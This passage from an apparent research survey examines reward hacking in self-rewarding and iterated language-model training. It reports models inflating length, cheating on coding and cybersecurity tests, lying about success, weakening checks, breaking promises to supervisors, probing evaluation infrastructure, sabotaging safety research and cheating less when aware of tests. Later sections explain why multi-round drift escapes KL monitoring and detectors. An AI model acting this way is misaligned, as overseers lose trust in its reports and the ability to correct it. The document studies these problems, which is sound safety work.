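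A longer answer is an improvement if the extra text helps with the task, for example by supplying a missing step in a proof, but a hack if the text only raises the score. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning in the long answers. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, the model gave a numbered list of explanations, one of which wrongly described a full moon as almost as luminous as the sun.

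The case of Yuan and colleagues' model is less clear. The researchers also preferred the later versions in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, but they were judging their own model, and people can be biased towards long answers too. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics, though they point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests. Some of the added length was probably useful, but the results do not show how much.

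Developers can counter the bias during training. Liu and colleagues added a length term to DPO, so that training increases

log σ(β · m + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|)).

Here m is the usual DPO comparison of the chosen answer y_w with the rejected answer y_l, |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and α was 0.02. At the start of a round m is zero, so without the length term every pair's gradient is scaled by 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the factor drops to 0.12, because length already accounts for most of the preference. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.88, so the model learns about seven times as much from the pair. With this penalty in the second and third rounds, answers averaged 2,045 characters at the end of training.

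Chen and colleagues corrected the data instead. Their method, DICE, uses a score that any DPO-trained model provides as a by-product, called the implicit reward:

β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

A model can score its own answers by how much more probable earlier training made them than they were under the reference model. When a model ranked its answers this way, the winners in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to length and chose the strength that brought the average gap closest to zero, which left the winners 21 characters shorter than the losers. They also mixed in preference pairs from the model's original DPO training so that the model did not rely entirely on its own rankings.

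DICE raised the length-controlled win rates of two models by 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points. Even when the average length gap is near zero, answers can be too long for some prompts and too short for others. A length penalty also doesn't correct the judge's other biases.

### Training the judge on its own judgements

Developers might address a self-rewarding model's weak judgement by training that skill directly. In *Meta-Rewarding*, the model writes answers, grades them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares pairs of its own judgements, each consisting of a grade and an explanation. DPO trains the model on the preferred answers and judgements.

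*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports four rounds of training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each one 11 times. To control length, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those scoring near the top. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control. Answers grew by only about 100 characters.

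But the meta-judge developed its own biases. When two judgements gave an answer different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose whichever judgement came first 48% and then 88% of the time. A judgement could now win by giving a high score, whether or not the answer deserved it. The average grade for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

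This is reward hacking in the judging itself, where the judge's grades are the hacked outputs. It also makes the reward less useful, because when nearly every answer gets full marks, the grades don't separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they write that the position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

It is uncertain whether the training improved the judge. In one test, the model picked the best and worst of seven answers written by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By round four, GPT-4 agreed with its choice in 79.3% of the cases without ties, compared with 78.4% for ordinary self-rewarding. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. The higher win rate is therefore better evidence that the model learned to write answers GPT-4 rates highly than that it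 became a much better judge.

Larger models may avoid some of these problems. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), models with up to 72 billion parameters judged individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of grading the whole answer. They remained good judges in later rounds without any new judging examples. A reasoning step may be easier to assess than the helpfulness of a whole answer.

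### Five rounds of self-rewarding

Few experiments run long enough to show what happens after the early gains. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran five rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3 after initial fine-tuning. The model ranked its own answers by their implicit reward. They then tested it on five sets of questions with known answers, so length or an agreeable tone could not raise its score.

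| Average accuracy | Fine-tuned model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Ordinary self-rewarding helped slightly in the first round, but the losses then grew with each round. Almost none of the decline was visible after two rounds, when Yuan and colleagues stopped. The weaker Llama-2, however, fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in only two rounds. With an external reward model as the judge, Llama-2 rose to 59.4%, but that judge also used the correct answers.

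CREAM slows the decline by checking each judge against its predecessor. The current model and the previous one both rank five answers to each prompt. The consistency rate C is the fraction of pairs they order the same way, averaged over all prompts. Training gives weight C to the current model's preferences and 1 − C to the reverse preferences. The two cancel out when training starts if C = 0.5, so the model learns almost nothing when the judges agree no more often than chance.

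Under ordinary self-rewarding, C was 0.39 in the first comparison and 0.46 in the second. Successive judges disagreed about most pairs, so random errors in the labels probably caused part of the decline. Errors must be more consistent than this for a hack to spread. Under CREAM, C rose to 0.92, and the model's rankings also became more accurate, though they were still wrong in at least 30% of cases.

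Agreement between successive judges cannot reveal a bias they share. If both score long answers higher, C is high and training rewards length at nearly full strength. An independent judge can reveal the bias, but only if it doesn't share it. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, replacing the model's own grades with those of a 34-billion-parameter reward model lowered the first round's length-controlled win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%. The researchers suspected that the external model also had a length bias.

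### Rewards from a majority vote

These early experiments used mostly open-ended questions and models that are weak by current standards. By 2025, much of the research on self-rewarding had moved to mathematical reasoning, where majority voting can replace grading. The model solves a problem many times, and every solution that reaches the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

A majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. According to a standard formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of votes grows, if the votes are independent and each has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 votes and 98% of the time with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those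 figures fall to 25% and 2%, so adding votes makes a wrong label more likely.

Training on the vote creates a feedback loop, because each update makes the winning answer more common in the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this reward on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took the vote from 32 solutions per problem and updated the model after every 16 problems. The model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at roughly double its original level. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers.

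With the third training set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 mostly difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 solutions then agreed, so the model earned full reward without doing any mathematics. The same collapse occurred on an easier training set after more than two passes through the data.

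This hack works because the model's own solutions determine which answer counts as correct. Under a fixed answer key, the repeated answer would be wrong on almost every problem, but under a majority vote it counts as correct as soon as most of the solutions contain it. Shafayat and colleagues therefore took the votes once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels throughout training. Performance was similar to the best achieved with the changing vote, and training stayed stable. Some of the fixed labels must have been wrong, but the model could no longer earn reward for an answer just by repeating it.

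Freezing the judge therefore prevents this collapse, because the repeated answer received no reward until the judge changed. Answers still grew longer with a frozen judge because it already favoured long ones.

The researchers also found that correct answers to 1% of DAPO's problems were enough to tell when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when the researchers identified easy problems by how strongly the votes agreed instead of using correct answers.

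The number of problems may also matter. When the researchers trained the model on only the 30 problems from a competition, its solutions to each problem converged on a single answer, but accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that the model settled on an answer to each problem before it found the shortcut, and then had nothing to learn from because every solution earned the same reward.

Later work shows that success also depends on what the model knew beforehand. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. The Qwen models, which had strong earlier training in mathematics and science, improved in those subjects even with rewards derived from their own outputs, but they struggled with graph problems. The Llama models did not improve reliably in any of the three. Shafayat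 and colleagues therefore tested a favourable case when they used a mathematics model.

Rahman and colleagues changed the outcome by preparing the model differently. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on more mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved under the same kinds of reward that had failed before. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

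Newer voting methods are designed to keep the judge from following the policy too closely. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Co-Rewarding, which compares answers across related questions and uses a slowly changing teacher model. Another method, TTRL-Guard, monitors the vote for signs that correct answers are disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the tendency to confirm earlier mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

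### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed argument that repeated self-rewarding is stable. It defines the reward for an answer as the answer's log-probability under the current model, log π_t(y|x). Answers to which the model already assigns high probability therefore get higher rewards, without a separate grading step.

Their main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. After T rounds with n samples each, the fraction of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no more than

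1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any top answer has during training, and γ measures that answer's lead over the second most likely one. The number κ₀ is large if the first model spreads its probability over many answers. The effect of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so such a model can still become confident. A single round can fail for it, which is why Fu and colleagues consider repetition essential.

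The theorem does not guarantee that the favourite answer is right. With this reward, an ideal update raises each answer's probability to some power greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right one with probability 0.4 and a third with probability 0.1, and each round squares and rescales these numbers. The wrong answer's probability rises to 0.60 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.97 after four, which is a success by the theorem's measure.

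In the odds model, the wrong answer's advantage over the right one always equals the current odds, so it grows from 1.25 in the first round to 1.6 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Fu and colleagues' result, which they describe as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, is that the effect of the first model's uncertainty fades. The first model still determines which answer wins, because ideal updates never change the order of the answers.

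The guarantee therefore does not cover a systematically biased judge. It also does not apply directly to the graders that Yuan and colleagues or the Meta-Rewarding researchers used, since a grade out of five can favour an answer that the model was unlikely to write. Because the analysis assumes that all answers have the same length, it cannot predict whether answers will get longer.

The same process is useful when a model's most likely answer is usually right, because it makes a right answer that was only slightly more likely than the others nearly certain. Fu and colleagues cite recent experiments on reasoning tasks in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that such gains can be expected in subjects that the model had already been trained on extensively.

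## How hacks pass from one model generation to the next

Self-rewarding models can compound their own errors within a few rounds. A slower feedback loop runs between releases, when developers use a finished model to help make its successor. If the successor starts from a newly pretrained base, it inherits none of the old weights, so a hack can reach it only through something the older model left behind, such as the examples it wrote, the tasks and graders it built, the token probabilities it supplies as a teacher, or public text about its behaviour.

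### Examples written by the older model

Hacks pass most directly to a new model when it is fine-tuned on an older model's answers, and this route also has the best evidence. In Countdown-Code, hacks in 1.2% of a teacher model's solutions were enough to make some student models start hacking. Whether a new generation learns to hack therefore depends heavily on how many hacks the previous model's accepted work contains.

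Rogero cites two counts that suggest how much the share of hacked outputs can vary. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If a developer trained on every successful attempt, 63% of the examples would be hacked from the first round. The other count comes from Transluce, which searched transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where agents lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. In one collection, nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

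Neither count shows that a developer trained a successor on this material. The first problem is easier to prevent because developers can remove the known solutions from the environment, as Beam's developers did with later repository history. Most user sessions have no hidden test to check claims of success against, so false claims are harder to remove.

An older model's work can also influence a newer one without any training, if the newer one reads it in a shared repository or log. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record,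 compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This copying doesn't change the model's weights, so it may end when the session does. But it increases the number of hacks in the session's outputs, and if a developer collects those outputs for training, the training data would include many copies of one agent's shortcut.

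### Tasks and graders that the older model builds or checks

Will Brown, who works on reinforcement learning for language models, argued in September 2026 that hacking persists when models build and check the next round's tasks. He based this conjecture on practical experience, not experiments. It is plausible because a model that reviews its own tasks is likely to miss the same flaws it missed when writing them.

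Suppose an older model writes 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them have a loophole. The model would classify half of these loopholes as flaws and the other half as legitimate ways to finish the task. When it reviews the tasks, it finds and removes 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. This leaves 50 flawed tasks, and 45 of them contain loopholes that the model classifies as legitimate and would exploit itself. A successor trained on these tasks earns reward for the same exploits. If it also learns to classify them as legitimate, it will miss them when it reviews tasks for the next model.

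The loop depends on the reviewer sharing the writer's blind spots. A reviewer that found 90% of each kind would leave only ten flawed tasks, five of each.

Some evidence suggests that models treat their own shortcuts as legitimate. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave frontier models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and used a language model to look for violations. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. When the institute asked them afterwards about suspicious or prohibited actions, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they reported what they had done, they often called it allowed. A model that considers a shortcut allowed is unlikely to remove it from a successor's tasks, though it might be stricter when reviewing tasks than when judging its own conduct.

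Tasks can also reward hacking by mistake. If a test expects the wrong result, it rejects every correct program, and only a hack can pass. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) created this situation deliberately by making the tests incorrect for 103 coding problems. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct hints about two hacks, ending the program before the tests run and writing the expected outputs directly into the code. They trained the model for only 24 steps of four problems each. In the runs where it learned to hack, it hacked almost 100% of the time by the end.

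As on the hard prompts in rejection sampling, no correct outputs competed with the hacks. Model-written task sets would normally contain far fewer wrong tests than this one, and the hints made the hacks easy to find. But the choice is the same on each task with a wrong test. The AI Security Institute created a similar case by accident when it misconfigured a task and made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways to cheat, and eventually ran code on an external service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

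The R-Zero study is the closest measurement of a loop like Brown's. In it, the share of self-generated questions that were valid roughly halved. The flaws were invalid questions, not exploitable tests, and all five rounds took place within one project. The study supports the idea that errors in model-built tasks can accumulate, but it does not show that such errors carry a particular hack from one release to another.

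### Token probabilities

A teacher can also pass on its preferences without writing any examples. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies a probability for each token. DeepSeek and Kimi are among the developers that have used the method in large training pipelines, according to Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They treat the teacher's probabilities as a reward. Each token that the student writes is reinforced in proportion to

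log π_T(token) − log π_S(token),

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token, given everything the student has written so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 90%, the result is +0.41. If the teacher gives it 20%, the result is −1.10. The teacher therefore acts as a judge of text that it might never have written.

Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to train the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematical reasoning for 100 iterations. They then tested the models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

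| Measure | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Answers with severe repetition | 0.0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The student learned to write extremely long and often repetitive answers, although the teacher seldom did so itself. The researchers traced this to the teacher's scores, which were already highest for the student's overlong, repetitive answers before training began. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict once it has started. Even a teacher that would never begin a loop may assign a high probability to the next repetition in one.

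Accuracy rose slightly despite the collapse, so the student had not simply learned to give wrong answers. The optimisation also looked normal, as the training loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run with a different teacher and student. In that run, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. With the same Qwen teacher, excluding from training any answers that reached the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about three percentage points. Fine-tuning the student on good examples first also helped.

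This route seems narrower than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers because it amplifies what the student already writes. The researchers looked for problems that a successfully trained student could solve and the original could not, but found none after up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual review. Similarly, a hack would probably pass to the student only if the student already produced it occasionally and the teacher assigned it a high probability. This fits the earlier comparison in *OPD Before RL*, where false claims of compliance were common in the student trained on complete teacher answers and rare in the one that wrote its own.

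A teacher that hacks would tend to assign high probability to its own hacks and so reinforce them whenever the student tried one. The Qwen case shows that even a teacher whose own outputs are clean can reward bad ones from a student. Developers who inspect only what an older model writes would therefore learn little about what it will reward as a teacher. The experiments used small students and mathematics problems, so they do not show how often this happens in larger pipelines.

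### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering may also fail if a trait passes through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards.

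The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student had different base models. The researchers also proved that if a student has the same initial weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are.

Under this condition, a release made by further training on the same base could pick up traits from its predecessor's outputs even after developers had removed every visible hack. A release with a newly pretrained base should be much less likely to pick them up. But Cloud and colleagues tested traits such as animal preferences and broad misalignment, so their experiments do not establish that a tendency to exploit tests would pass in the same way.

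### Public text about hacks

Public text can pass knowledge of a hack to any successor, whatever its base model, because new pretraining corpora include papers and news reports about how earlier models cheated. Reinforcement learning can then turn this knowledge into a habit.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers deliberately gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacks. They continued its training on a mixture of 99% ordinary documents and 1% synthetic documents describing the hacks. They then used reinforcement learning on coding environments from the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing ones that were vulnerable to these hacks.

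The model learned to use the hacks. As it hacked more, it also misbehaved more in other ways, including by trying to sabotage research on preventing reward hacking. The study shows that a model can use what it learned from documents to exploit a flawed reward, but its conditions favoured hacking. The documents described hacks that were known to work, all the environments were hackable, and a real corpus would probably contain a much smaller proportion of text about any one exploit.

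Jose and Stastny compared models with and without such documents more directly. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary text, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the result, and then began reinforcement learning. Nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs without the documents. The documents both explained the hacks and approved of them, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

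The approving tone also failed to make the models safer. The researchers had hoped that models that saw hacking as acceptable would not misbehave in other ways. In tests before reinforcement learning, the models did describe hacking more favourably. But after learning to hack, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for broader misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents.

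In the odds model, knowledge of a hack mainly raises its starting share. This matters most for hacks that a model would rarely discover on its own. If the environment gives the hack no advantage, a higher starting share has no further effect.

Most public writing on reward hacking condemns it, but describing a hack still explains how to do it. Vaid's experiments give some reason to doubt that the disapproval helps. When only the label on a teammate's cheat changed, most agents copied the cheat even if it was labeled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. But these agents had a working example in front of them, and a model that read about the same hack in pretraining might behave differently.

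Anthropic's paper contains canary strings, unique character sequences that let developers find a document and exclude it from training data. This works only if developers search for the strings, and it misses articles that retell the paper without them.

### Cheating rates from release to release

If hacks accumulated between generations and nothing removed them, each release should cheat more than the last. The AI Security Institute's tests included three successive OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could move each rate by about three percentage points, so the differences are too small to show a trend.

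The institute also found no clear relation between cheating and capability across developers. It concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect cheating. The reported rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor can miss cheating.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero notes that Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models, while *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. These tests use different tasks and count different actions, so a change in the ranking doesn't necessarily mean the models changed.

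The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It runs many models on the same tests, which makes them easier to compare. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the tracker's reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives the reward-hacking rates for several models near the top and bottom of the ranking.

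| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Both Gemini 4 models cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is evidence against any simple prediction that newer models must cheat more. But the models are not successive versions of one product, and the results don't show which data, tasks or graders they inherited. The Gemini 4 models may not have inherited a tendency to cheat, or later training may have suppressed it.

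A low cheating rate may also reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test environment, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less even without the added line. The author calls the work tentative, and the result comes from a single environment designed to tempt models into cheating.

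Anthropic's audits point to growing test awareness too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares results in which a judge used readings of a model's internal activity to decide whether awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. The judge decided that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, so nobody can use them to correct a cheating rate.

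### Following the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a more general tendency than cheating. They studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how strongly the model follows the grader.

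In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average preference for the grader's side also tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Its preferences in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little.

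Training a model to hack had a similar effect. The gap on a question of coding style was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, and 33 points for the unmodified model. A hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

The central measurement tracks behaviour, which can increase without more explicit reasoning about graders. In separate tests, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their written reasoning about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cites related signs in Anthropic's models. A monitor of internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether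 it could exploit its environment for reward.

Growing attention to the grader is consistent with the low rates in Gray Swan's tests, because a model that follows its grader will avoid cheating when it expects a penalty and may cheat when it expects a reward. If developers use that model to write examples or build tasks, the number of hacks it passes on could depend on what it expects from the checks in that pipeline. A public benchmark does not measure those expectations.

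Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints within one run, where each later checkpoint continues from the earlier weights. Their results show what reinforcement learning can add during one generation, but not what the next model inherits from it. Gray Swan compares finished models whose developers changed the base model, the data and the safety training together. To measure inheritance, researchers would have to train the same successor twice, once with the older model's hacks in its data and once without. Khalifa and colleagues did this on a small scale with the Countdown examples.

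## Why drift over many rounds is harder to detect than hacking in one run

Developers who suspect hacking in a single reinforcement learning run can compare the trained model with the one they started from. After several rounds, the hack may already be present in the latest starting model, the stored examples and the judge, so developers have fewer unaffected references to compare against. Some of the difficulties this creates follow from mathematics, some have experimental support, and a few rest mainly on argument.

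### The comparison point moves

If each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the reference for the KL divergence, the measured divergence resets to zero at the start of each round.

Suppose each of a model's outputs has a score, such as one for flattery, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the mean by m, the KL divergence from the old distribution is m²/2 nats. A shift of one standard deviation per round therefore produces a divergence of 0.5 nats in every round. After eight rounds, the mean has moved by 8 and the divergence from the first model is 8²/2 = 32 nats, whereas the eight per-round divergences add up to only 4 nats.

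Adding up the divergence from each round underestimates the total because divergence grows with the square of the distance, and a flawed scorer tends to push the outputs in the same direction every round. The sum would be right if each round's shift were at right angles to all earlier shifts, as random changes in a space with many dimensions nearly are.

A spreading hack can escape notice in the same way. In the odds model with a = 2 and a starting share of 1%, if we measure only whether each output is a hack, no round differs from the previous one by more than 0.06 nats. Yet after eight rounds, hacks make up 72% of outputs, and the divergence from the first model is 2.7 nats. A measurement on complete outputs would also include every legitimate change, which could easily hide a difference of 0.06 nats.

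Moya and colleagues show that if a policy's KL divergence from its reference is at most K nats, the two policies' probabilities of hacking differ by at most √(K/2). For K = 0.02, this is 10 percentage points, so a policy trained against a fixed reference that never hacks can hack at most 10% of the time. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the limit allows another 10 points every round, and hacking could reach 50% after five rounds.

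Drift over many rounds is hard to detect because the change in each round can be small even when the total is large. Developers can remove this difficulty by keeping the first model permanently and comparing later models with it, but they would still have to find out whether the changes are improvements.

### Hacks become part of the normal data

One way to find hacks is to flag outputs that differ from the rest, which works while hacks are rare. In the example with a = 2, hacks grow to more than half of the outputs in the seventh round. From then on, correct outputs are the unusual ones, so this method would begin to flag them.

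*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) measured how much detecting a hack depends on the other examples shown with it. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations between users and coding agents, of which 249 contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and software engineers checked them. The paper tested six language models as detectors, on single conversations and on groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single conversations and up to 63% on groups. The score accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms.

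All six models also became better at naming the kind of hack when the researchers raised the share of hack-free conversations in a group from 25% to 90%. This suggests that detection should get worse from round to round if reviewers draw their comparisons from a training set that is filling up with hacks. TRACE can't test this directly, because it consists of synthetic conversations and has no training rounds.

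Signs of approval also misled the detectors. When the user had overlooked the hack and accepted the solution, the detectors often took this as a reason to call the conversation clean. A reviewer who knows that every example in a filtered training set has passed some check may make the same mistake.

A contaminated reference policy can even restore a hack. Moya and colleagues analyse a penalty that keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers near its value in the reference policy. When one answer is correct and the other is a hack, and the current policy favours the correct one more strongly than the reference does, the penalty makes the correct answer less likely and the hack more likely.

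### Judges and monitors with the same blind spots

If the judge, the monitor and the policy all come from the same earlier models, they may overlook the same hacks. The evidence for this is mixed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine language models to judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The answers came from a set of 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects. The researchers also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using

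κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

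These were academic questions, and a more direct test on reward hacking found little favouritism. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that agents can take. Claude and GPT models judged 1,258 runs, and the researchers measured how the gap between the two judges changed when an agent came from a judge's own family. It changed by −0.82 percentage points for the Claude family and +2.51 for the GPT family, and both uncertainty ranges included zero. But this comparison could not detect a hack that both judges missed.

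Deshpande and colleagues' results suggest that judges from different companies may miss many of the same hacks. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, while the same model run three times agreed with itself on 90.1%. Some of this agreement was on correct verdicts, but switching to another company's model changed the result no more often than rerunning the same one.

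According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), averaging across a panel of judges suppresses errors peculiar to one judge but leaves those that all the judges share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) attributes one shared error to judging without a reference answer. A judge that sees only the candidate's answer can accept a plausible error, and using larger or more varied judges doesn't solve this. The paper recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's.

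A model trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn the judge's errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges were somewhat more doubtful about certain kinds of correct answer, and the models trained on their verdicts learned to refuse to give such answers at all. Using a jury of judges did not prevent this. These judges rejected good answers, whereas hacks work by getting judges to accept bad ones, but the result shows how a slight tendency in a judge can become a firm rule in the next model, which developers might then use as a judge.

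### A training record with no sign of the hack

Moya and colleagues proved that even a complete record of training can be useless for detecting hacks. Their record includes all prompts, outputs and verdicts, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. As in their analysis of how hacks grow, they assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output.

Suppose a verifier accepts two programs, A and B. Training would run identically whether both are correct or B contains hard-coded answers and fails on inputs the verifier never tries. In both cases, training starts from the same weights, so with the same random choices it produces the same output, receives the same verdict and makes the same update. Moya and colleagues repeat this argument for every step to show that the records never differ.

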